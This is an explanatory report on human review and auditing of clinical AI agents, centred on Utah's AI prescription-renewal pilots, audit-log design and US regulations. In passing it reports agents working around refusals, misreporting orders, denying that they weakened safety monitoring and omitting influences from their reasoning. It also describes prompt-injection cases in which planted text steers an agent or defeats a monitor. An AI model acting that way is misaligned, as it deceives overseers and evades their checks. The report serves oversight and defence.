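Showing reviewers the underlying evidence has the best experimental support as a way to help them catch mistakes. People in Hossain and colleagues' study approved fewer harmful requests when they could see the original limits and the full history. In Ghafouri's tests, which used language models as reviewers, seeing the EHR's own responses helped, but seeing the agent's reasoning did not. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes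 increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

None of these studies varied only the time available for review. Reviewers need enough time to open the chart, but having that time doesn't ensure that they will. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and the faulty advice still misled many of them.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience and training help reviewers catch mistakes. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than their junior colleagues, but when the suggestion was wrong, they were still wrong more than half the time. The Pakistani doctors could still be misled after a 20-hour AI course. Since every doctor in that trial had taken the course, we can't tell whether it helped.

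A reviewer also needs the power to refuse. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compared three levels of alert at one hospital. Of the prescriptions flagged at each level, 96.9% were intercepted after mandatory alerts, 54.2% after warnings and 1% after reminders. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so the strength of the alert may not explain the whole difference. The power to refuse is not enough by itself, since everyone in Yan's study could block an action with one click.

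An agent also must not work around a refusal. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that a coding agent continued by another route after several refusals, and that it was unclear whether the new route stayed within the same limits. A doctor who rejects a drug should be able to rule out the whole treatment, so that the agent doesn't propose a similar drug.

Some evidence supports sending fewer requests. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission withdrew and redesigned its system, and doctors accepted alerts more readily once there were 75% fewer, though this was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital. In Yan's study, people did not block more overreach when the number of requests was cut from 18 to ten. Requests that also explain why the action was flagged might work better, but Yan didn't test that.

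Seeded test errors are mistakes that a clinic plants among real proposals, much as the DisMech project plans to do with its database entries. Without them, a clinic can't easily work out what share of errors its reviewers catch, because the missed errors stay hidden. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a plausible range of roughly 56% to 81%. Researchers have used seeded errors to measure performance, but none of the studies here tested whether routine seeding keeps reviewers alert.

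The seeded errors should include omissions and wrong patients as well as obvious overdoses, or the test will overestimate how many mistakes reviewers catch. The ordering software also has to stop every order with a seeded error before it reaches the pharmacy, because some doctors will sign it.

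## What happened when Utah began to remove the doctor's approval?

Having a doctor approve every action takes time and still lets some errors through, which is one reason to consider dropping the approval for routine decisions. In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot that would do this in stages for prescription renewals. For $4, patients can ask an AI from Doctronic to renew an existing prescription. At first a doctor approves each renewal, and later the AI would send renewals to the pharmacy by itself.

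In July doctors were still approving every renewal, and the state doesn't appear to have moved any drugs to the next stage since. Because the results so far come from an AI working under a doctor's approval, they provide little evidence about how safe it would be alone.

### What the AI may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* allows the company's AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Although its title includes the word "draft", the company and two state agencies signed it in October 2025. The AI can't start a new drug, change the treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The original list had 192 drugs in nine groups, from heart medicines to eye drops. It included apixaban and rivaroxaban, two newer drugs that prevent clots, but not warfarin.

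A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Software matches the name to the patient and reads the drug and dose. If it can't, the request ends there.
3. Doctronic looks up the patient in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If there is a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
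4. The AI asks the patient why they take the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It also asks whether they have had any blood tests the drug requires.
5. The AI either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor, for example because the answers conflict or the case is too complex.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician in person or by video.

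This is a fairly strict form of bounded authority, because software can easily enforce the list, the duration and the ban on changing treatment. The fourth step is weaker because the software has to rely on what the patient reports about a recent illness.

### When the doctor's approval would end

The contract sets out three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends the renewal and a doctor reviews it afterwards. In the third, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Moving from the first phase to the second crosses Liu and Liu's delegation boundary.

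Reports differ on when the first phase ends because the state changed the rule. Under the signed contract, the first phase covered the first 250 patients and the second phase covered 1,000 more. According to the Office's later *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office approves the move. That adds up to 2,250 prescriptions across all nine groups. The published change doesn't mention the 1,000 cases in the second phase, so it is unclear whether that number also applies to each group.

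The licensing division confirmed in April 2026 that the pilot was in phase one. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that it was still in phase one in July, although the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. The contract's 12-month term ended in October. The Office can grant an extension but says extensions aren't automatic, and it is unclear whether it has granted one.

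### The early results

In the pilot's early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and doctors judged 31% of the escalations overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that would mean:

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated the case | 193 | 87 |

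The 87 unnecessary escalations took some of a doctor's time. The 65 disputed renewals matter more, because in phase three most of them would go to the pharmacy without review. A doctor may have objected for a minor reason, such as preferring a 30-day supply to a 90-day one. In a status report about three months after launch, the Office wrote that Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements it analysed as "minor-to-moderate" at most (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

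From January to September 2026, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. The radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published these figures on 22 October, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them. The summary doesn't explain what happened to the other requests. Some presumably went to a doctor, and some patients may have given up or failed the identity or label check.

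If only renewals that the AI completed count towards the thresholds, at most two of the nine drug groups could have reached 250. This may be why the first phase has lasted longer than the company expected.

Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns, and in each case both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. If the AI completed all 13, they made up more than 2% of the renewals it completed. This percentage is only a rough guide, because it isn't clear how serious the concerns were or how many renewals the doctors reviewed.

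Doctronic's own doctors review renewals before release, and the company reports the results to the state. It has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. As of November, the state was checking these figures with the help of ten volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor. Volunteers can do this well, but the check would be more useful if it came before the figures were made public.

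Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) gives a still higher figure of more than 99%, which it attributes to the state's Department of Commerce, citing Doctronic's data. The figure may come from a company study, attached to the contract, of 500 urgent care consultations by video or phone, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. If so, the figure isn't about renewals.

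"No adverse events" is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a doctor who approves every renewal can stop a dangerous one before it causes harm. The number of dangerous renewals the AI proposed is a better measure of how it would perform alone.

### How much 250 cases can show

If doctors check 250 renewals in one drug group and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be high enough to harm many patients once the service grows.

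If each renewal has a probability *p* of containing a serious error, the chance of finding none in *n* renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table shows what the rule implies for the thresholds in Utah's pilots.

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors per 10,000 renewals at that rate |
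|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

Counting by drug group was a real improvement because the original rule, with 250 patients spread evenly over nine groups, would have put only about 28 in each. With no serious errors in 28 cases, the upper limit on the serious error rate is about 10%. Some groups could have had far fewer cases, and we can learn very little about drugs that can cause bleeding from a good record with eye drops.

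The calculation assumes that the doctors notice every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit after 250 clean cases doubles to 2.4%. It also assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones. The Office acknowledges that the people who choose the service may be unusual in ways nobody has measured. Early users might be younger and healthier than those who would use it if it became the normal way to renew a prescription.

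Whether a rate of 1.2% would be acceptable depends partly on how often doctors make serious errors when they renew the same drugs. The pilot has no comparison group, so it doesn't measure this.

The sampling in phase three would be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and three contain a serious error. A random 10% sample has about a 27% chance of including at least one, and a 5% sample about 14%. Random sampling is reasonable for tracking common minor faults, but finding rare dangerous ones requires a targeted search, such as reviewing every renewal of a clot-preventing drug for a patient over 80.

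### Why agreement with a doctor isn't proof of safety

Most people who ask to renew a long-term medicine should probably get it, so software can easily reach a high rate of agreement with doctors. If a doctor would refuse 30 of 1,000 requests, software that approved everything would agree with the doctor 97% of the time but miss all 30 refusals. Doctronic's AI is much more cautious and escalated more than a quarter of cases in the early results. But the example shows why the state should separately report how many of the doctor's refusals the AI caught.

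Doctors also disagree with one another. According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for the licensing board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This provides a baseline for judging agreement rates of 91% or 97%, but it still only compares opinions and doesn't show whether patients later had a bleed or a fall.

Doctors who see the AI's recommendation first may also be inclined to accept it, as the studies of automation bias found. The contract doesn't require them to decide before they see it. Having them decide first in even one case in ten would give a fairer measure of how often they agree with the AI.

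Doctronic's contract lists agreement with doctors as a measure but sets no minimum. Legion Health has a later pilot in which an AI renews some psychiatric medicines. *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, published by TechRepublic, reports that this AI must reach more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage. If the two companies calculate agreement in the same way, neither Doctronic's early 91% nor its later 97% would have met Legion Health's requirements.

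A company that wants to advance has a reason to choose agreeable reviewers, so the reliability of a pass mark depends on how independent the reviewing doctors are.

### What the AI can't see

The AI and the doctor can also agree because both lack the same fact. Suppose a patient takes apixaban and their kidney function has worsened since the last prescription, but they feel well and don't know about the test result. The label is genuine, the pharmacy record shows the same dose as before, and the patient's answers are all reassuring, so the AI approves the renewal. If the reviewing doctor has only the information Doctronic collected, the doctor may approve it too, and the case counts as a success.

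Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues made this criticism in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, they noted that public materials don't show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. Reviewing more cases would not fix this, because the reviewers would keep missing the same problem.

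The state had already accepted much of the premise. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) lists information that may appear in a full patient record but be missing from a pharmacy record, including blood pressure trends, a recent pregnancy, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, and a hospital's decision to stop a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy's data. The office also conceded that such information matters most in long-term treatment.

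The Office nevertheless decided not to require access to patients' records. It recommended that Doctronic ask each patient, on the first or second visit, either to let it retrieve their record or to have a free video appointment. The patient could decline both, and Doctronic would record the reason.

The Office argues, in part, that other prescribers also work with limited information. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days without the prescriber's permission, and busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. The Office acknowledges in its memo that the comparison is limited, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may know them, and an emergency doctor can examine them.

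The memo also argues, less convincingly, that full records would add little because the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the contract's list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. It also includes apixaban, rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, for which the memo proposes new laboratory requirements.

Those proposals are sensible. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would last 30 days. The patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90 and twice a year after that, and Doctronic would need current laboratory values before releasing the drug. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a doctor at day 60 and then every quarter.

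The memo also proposed dropping flecainide (a drug for irregular heartbeat) and similar medicines. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills.

Patients who agree to share their record could also help settle the dispute. Doctronic could make each decision without the record, then repeat it with the record and count how often the decision changed. If it almost never changed for blood pressure drugs but often did for diuretics, the state would know which drugs should require access to the record. These patients may differ from those who decline, but this would still be better evidence than either side has now.

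### The licensing board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board wrote to the state on 20 April 2026, asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and new interactions, adjusts the dose and confirms that the drug still works. Patients who skip this review may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians has also stressed the need for reassessment.

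The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients he sees after six months have often had a change in their health or circumstances. Doctronic asks about such changes, but it can't take a blood pressure reading or notice that a patient has become confused, and patients can't report changes they don't recognise.

The board also complained that it had learned of the pilot only after it launched. According to Perrone, the pilot's oversight panel had five AI specialists and no doctors.

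The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. Two officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. They also invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals. The board has since set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office.

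The reply is a good reason to let phase one continue, but it doesn't address the board's objection to phases two and three, in which the AI would send renewals before any doctor reviews them. Outside security researchers found weaknesses when they deliberately misused Doctronic's technology, although the state concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

The argument for going further is that it would improve access to care. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets in the meantime may stop treatment. Both the state and Doctronic cite an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

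That number is too broad to support the pilot by itself. People also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and a faster renewal helps only some of them. The Office said in its spring status report that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of its measurements of them for later phases.

Much of the disagreement is about what the AI is replacing. The board compares it with a careful reassessment by a doctor, while the state compares it with a hurried approval from a queue or no renewal at all. Both comparisons are fair for some patients. A person with a regular doctor and a complicated heart condition could lose a lot by skipping the reassessment, but a healthy person who needs more allergy tablets would lose very little. This is a reason to move low-risk drug groups forward first, which the new counting rule allows.

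Keeping the list of drugs short would also help. Michelle Mello, a professor at Stanford, regards most of the drugs on it as low risk but warns that one approved use of AI can quickly lead to many more (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*).

### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, covering acne treatment, further prescription renewals and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's in that its AI assesses the patient's skin condition and issues a new prescription. No doctor has previously decided that the patient should have the drug.

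The drugs themselves are much safer. The AI can choose only from mild treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. The software has to block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. If the AI mistook another skin condition for acne, the result would usually be irritation and a delay in proper treatment. A wrong renewal of a clot-preventing drug could be fatal, even though a doctor originally chose the drug.

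Nolla's thresholds are lower than Doctronic's. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), doctors must approve the AI's decisions for the first 100 patients, then they review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and after that they check a sample.

| Pilot | Approval before release | Review afterwards | Agreement needed to leave the first stage |
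|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients in the original contract | No figure in the original contract |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | More than 98% |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | At least 95% |

After 100 patients without a serious error, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors is still 3%. That would be alarming for heart drugs but may be tolerable for creams, if the software reliably turns away pregnant patients and others it must exclude. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter test than the required patient numbers. Two independent doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage, and a company can apply to advance only after "hundreds of cases" in which the AI never missed a mandatory exclusion.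 One hundred patients would hardly count as "hundreds of cases", so the state should clarify which requirement applies.

The new pilots also require the company to report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, after which a doctor must approve every prescription again. Doctronic's original contract had no automatic return to doctor approval, although the state could end the agreement at any time. An automatic return is better because nobody has to argue that one bad case justifies a pause. But it depends on somebody reporting the event, and a patient whose face burns after using a cream may just throw it away without telling anyone.

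## What can an audit of an agent's actions show?

To check a claim such as Doctronic's 97% agreement with doctors, an auditor needs an audit trail that records what information the AI had in each case, what it recommended and what the doctor decided. Such a trail can show what an agent did and on whose authority, but it is much less useful for showing why the agent did it.

### What each entry should contain

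A list of tool calls leaves out much of what an investigator needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) compared such a list with a fuller record in 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. The list revealed 16.7% of the faults and the fuller record 98.3%, with no false alarms from either. The fuller record was designed with these kinds of fault in mind, so it would probably miss more faults of other kinds.

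The planted faults are realistic, though. In some runs, the harness shortened the agent's history to save space and lost one of the user's conditions. In others, the agent reused an old approval after the harness restored an earlier state.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a record of the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It also covers the material the agent used, the software versions and any delegation from another agent. In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto would also link every action to a mandate that comes from a named authority and has an expiry date, but this proposal is untested.

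Two entries for the warfarin agent might look like this:

| Field | Refused action | Approved action |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:58 | 10:02 |
| Person and agent | Dr Patel, test-finding agent | Dr Patel, test-finding agent |
| Authority relied on | Permission to draft clotting tests, expires 31 December | The same permission, plus approval 311, used once |
| Versions | Model 4.1, policy 12 | Model 4.1, policy 12 |
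| Material read | Last clotting result, medicine list | Last clotting result, medicine list, pending orders |
| Exact call | Change warfarin from 5 mg to 4 mg, patient 51206 | Order clotting test, patient 51206 |
| Gate's decision | Refused, because the role excludes dose changes | Held for approval, then allowed |
| Approver and what they saw | None | Dr Patel, who saw the patient's name, date of birth, test and laboratory |
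| Result and reversal | No change | Laboratory accepted order 7719, no reversal |

The audit entry names both the person and the agent because either name alone can mislead. In the system Thareja and colleagues describe, for example, the audit trail alone doesn't show whether the user or the agent submitted a job.

The authority field should record the limits that applied when the agent acted, because somebody may change them later, as happened with the injection limit in Liu and colleagues' Toronto laboratory. It should also record how many times the agent has used each approval. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which one approval led to several executions when an agent retried a step or resumed after a crash.

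The record of what the approver saw helps explain a bad approval. If the screen showed only "clotting test", Dr Patel could not have noticed that the test was for the wrong patient.

The log should include refused actions, even though they changed nothing. If an agent that should only find overdue tests keeps trying to change doses, its instructions may be badly written, or it may be following instructions planted in a document.

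### Making the record hard to alter

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of a mistake, perhaps by deleting files it takes for clutter. The harness or the gate should therefore write the entries and store them on a separate system that the agent's account can't change. The storage should also be append-only, so software can add entries but can't change or delete them. If someone cancels an order, the log gets a new entry that refers to the old one.

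An administrator who controls the storage may still be able to alter it. Chained digests make this easier to detect. In the simple version in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), a program calculates each entry's digest from the entry's contents and the previous digest. The chain starts from a fixed value:

> digest of entry i = H(digest of entry i − 1, contents of entry i)

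H is the digest function, usually one called SHA-256.

Suppose a doctor approves 20 mEq of potassium, but a software fault sends the pharmacy an order for 40. For easy arithmetic, each entry below is a single number. H multiplies the previous digest by 3, adds the entry's number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The starting digest is 10.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
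| 1. Agent reads a potassium level of 3.1 | 31 | 3 × 10 + 31 = 61 | 61 |
| 2. Doctor approves 20 mEq | 20 | 3 × 61 + 20 = 203, remainder 9 | 9 |
| 3. Pharmacy receives an order for 40 mEq | 40 | 3 × 9 + 40 = 67 | 67 |

Somebody later changes the dose in entry 2 to 40, so that the doctor appears to have approved the larger dose. A checking program recalculates the entry's digest and gets 29, but the log has 9, so the program reports a mismatch.

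If the culprit also replaces the 9 with 29, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose digest should now be 30 instead of 67. The culprit can change that too, which makes the chain consistent again. Only someone who kept a copy of the original final digest, 67, could tell that the log had changed. SHA-256 doesn't prevent this either, because anyone who can edit the log can recalculate the whole chain.

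*aiAuthZ* (2026), an access-control system for agents, makes the latest digest of its log available for storage elsewhere. If a hospital sent this digest to an outside auditor every hour, the auditor could detect changes to any entry logged before the last copy.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these limits by tampering with simulated logs of 10,000 entries. A simple chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but not at the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Sealing entries in batches fixed this. The chain also failed to reveal any "fork", where the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each to different people. Detecting forks required an outside copy of the digests.

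The team put that copy on a public blockchain but consider write-once storage sufficient for an organisation's internal audits. The full system added about 48 microseconds per entry, which is negligible compared with the time a hospital database call takes.

A digest can't reveal an action that was never logged, or show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. To find missing actions, the hospital can compare the log with a separate record, such as the laboratory's own list of orders received.

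A detailed log also contains a lot of patient data. The chain can be limited to digests, while the hospital encrypts the full text and stores it elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted text after a set period without breaking the chain. An auditor can still confirm that the agent acted but can no longer see what it had read, so the hospital shouldn't erase the text too early to investigate errors that take a long time to surface. Shah and Kathrotia add that if the agent has saved something in its long-term memory, the source should be kept for as long as that memory exists.

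### Investigations, samples and live alarms

#### Reconstructing one event

An investigator usually starts from the harm and works backwards. Suppose an agent has sent a patient's chart to an unknown address. The log links the message to a note in the agent's memory, and the note to a scanned letter with a planted instruction that the agent read a week earlier.

An audit can show where a fault began more reliably if the log links each action to the material it was based on. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, software that followed these links found the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of faulty runs, compared with 48.3% without the links.

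Separate fields also make a long log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for the policy check on a harmful action, they got 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search by field returned only that one. The team had planted the incident and written the queries itself, so a real investigation would probably be messier.

#### Sampling for error rates

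An auditor who wants to know how often an agent goes wrong can check a random sample of its actions. The formula applied earlier to Utah's renewals also gives the chance that a sample misses a fault that occurs in 1% of actions:

| Actions checked | Chance of missing a 1% fault |
|---|---|
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

A clean sample of 100 is therefore weak evidence that the fault doesn't exist, and weaker still if the auditor overlooks some errors.

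The version fields can make sampling much more efficient. A fault that affects 1% of a year's actions may have begun with a model update and affect 10% of the actions since. If the auditor samples 30 actions taken after the update, the chance of missing the fault is about 4%.

The auditor also needs the original request, because a test that the doctor never asked for can still look medically reasonable.

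#### Live detection

Software can also check the log as it grows and raise an alarm. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using recorded runs of agents doing banking, travel and office tasks. They applied five general rules, one of which requires approval before any deletion.

The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. The main problem was that the recordings contained no approvals, so the rules in effect flagged every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. A hospital that logged approvals properly should get fewer false alarms, though the study didn't measure this.

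The alarm came before the final harmful step in 52.4% of the attacks and at that step in another 17.7%. When it came earlier, it came a median of one tool call before that step. An agent can make its next call within seconds, so the software has to pause the agent automatically instead of emailing someone.

More specific rules did better, such as one that checked where the agent had found the recipient of a payment. But one planted line of text could defeat a simple version of this check in at least 94% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The team fixed this by accepting a recipient only from the lookup that had actually returned it. A clinic could let an agent send a referral only to a fax number from the hospital's own directory, whatever an incoming letter says about the number.

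### Why the agent's explanation isn't evidence

If a doctor asks an agent why it ordered a test, the model writes a new explanation that may sound convincing but isn't a record of the computation that produced the order.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts can also omit things that influenced the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may omit less, but an auditor can't rule out an influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

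Agents also misreport what they did, which is easier to check. In the PhysicianBench tests, agents' notes listed orders that the agents had never created, and OpenAI has described an agent that falsely denied weakening its safety monitoring. To check such claims, the auditor should rely on the tool call and the hospital system's response.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their record. They argue that it varies between models and may contain private information, and that suppliers may prohibit customers from logging it. But it can give an investigator a useful lead, for instance if it quotes an instruction from a letter. A clinic that is allowed to keep the reasoning could store it separately and label it as the agent's own statement.

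Haryanto instead proposes that the agent cite specific records to justify each action. An auditor can then check whether a cited result exists, whether it was current and whether the agent opened it. If the agent's explanation for ordering a test is that the last one was ten weeks ago, but the log shows that it never opened the results, the explanation is false.

If an agent ordered a test after opening both a patient's results and a letter with a planted instruction, the log can't establish which of them led to the order. An investigator could rerun the case several times with and without the letter. If the agent orders the test only when the letter is present, the letter probably influenced the decision. But the reruns need the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

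### Rules and formats written mainly for human users

#### Patient records

US federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*) require organisations covered by HIPAA to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic patient data. This audit rule is broad enough to include an agent's activity, and the access rule in the same section explicitly mentions "software programs".

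The rule doesn't specify what a log entry must contain. The same section requires a unique name or number for each user, but if an agent uses Dr Patel's login, the log may show only her name. It may also omit the agent's instructions, the model version and any calls that the gate blocked before they reached the EHR.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the government has moved the expected date of the final changes to HIPAA's security rules from May 2026 to July 2027.

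Separate federal criteria apply to certified EHR software. The federal office for health information technology (ONC) proposed removing the criteria for tamper-resistant logs and audit reports, among others (*HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*). According to an investment newsletter, the final rule of October 2026 kept every privacy and security requirement (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*).

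#### Drug development and manufacturing

The regulation 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that companies keep under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires time-stamped audit trails of "operator entries and actions that create, modify, or delete electronic records". Changes must not obscure information recorded earlier.

This rule works well for a person who corrects a figure in a batch record. But an agent may read 40 documents, propose three corrections that the gate blocks, and then make a fourth. Only the fourth correction clearly falls under the rule's wording, although the investigator may need a record of all these actions. The same section requires policies that hold individuals responsible for actions under their electronic signatures, so the company also needs to record which of those actions an agent performed.

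According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide, the FDA uses discretion in enforcing some provisions of Part 11, including some on audit trails, but not in enforcing the underlying rules that require companies to keep records.

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter to a Michigan drug manufacturer that had used AI to create drug specifications, procedures and master production records. RAPS's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* quotes the agency as saying that the firm had to review these documents for accuracy and compliance. An audit trail that recorded only who uploaded the finished documents would not show that anyone had reviewed them.

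#### FHIR's two formats

FHIR, the standard for exchanging patient data, has two relevant formats. An AuditEvent records an event, such as opening or changing a record, with the time, the participants and the outcome. A Provenance entry describes where a piece of data came from and who or what contributed to it.

Both formats suit agents better than Part 11's wording does, because they allow a participant to be a device or software as well as a person. Provenance can also record that the software acted on someone's behalf. For the approved clotting test, it could list the agent, Dr Patel and the earlier result the agent used.

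The refused dose change would have no Provenance entry of its own, because the agent created no data for the entry to describe. The hospital could record the refusal as an AuditEvent with a failed outcome. But neither format has a dedicated field for the agent's instructions, the gate's rule or the screen that the approver saw. A hospital can add these as extensions, though software at another hospital may not be able to interpret them.

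## Who answers for an agent's action, and what do the rules require?

An audit trail may show that an agent drafted a dangerous order and that a doctor approved it, but it doesn't establish who should have prevented the error or who has to compensate the patient. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a separate law for medical agents. Both rely mainly on rules for medical devices, drug manufacturing and negligence, and the EU is also phasing in its AI Act.

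### When decision-support software is a medical device

In the United States, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, so the FDA can require evidence of safety before a company sells it. Since 2016 the law has excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's final guidance on this exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), isn't binding, but it shows developers when the agency expects to apply its device rules.

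To qualify for the exclusion, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

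So that clinicians can check the software's recommendations, developers should explain in plain language how it reaches them, which data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. In Faruq and Deoras (2026), *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, two FDA officials say, for example, that the FDA would focus its oversight on software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, but not on software that estimates longer-term risk from routine information.

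Software that gives a single recommendation, such as one antibiotic, fails the third condition. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

### Why software that acts fits the test badly

The exclusion is written for software that makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to a clinician. If an agent places an order by itself, the clinician has no recommendation to review. The table applies the guidance to the warfarin agent. The FDA has not ruled on this example, so the entries are interpretations.

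| What the agent does | Likely position under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Books an appointment for a blood test | Probably not a device, because the law separately excludes administrative support |
| Reminds the doctor that a test is overdue | Probably not a device, because the FDA lists a similar reminder for diabetes tests |
| Recommends one new dose to the doctor | Depends on whether other doses would be appropriate and whether the doctor can review the basis |
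| Changes the dose without asking | Probably a device, because no clinician reviews a recommendation |
| Advises the patient to change the dose | A device, because the recommendation goes to a patient |

One agent could do all five, so neither a single answer nor a single level of autonomy would work for the whole product. The FDA has a separate policy for products that combine device functions with other functions.

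An agent that drafts an order for a doctor to sign is closer to the software the exclusion describes. But the agent may have searched hundreds of entries and shown the doctor only four. The doctor can review those four carefully without learning that an omitted entry would have changed the decision. A general description of the language model wouldn't help, because the doctor needs to know what the agent searched in this patient's case.

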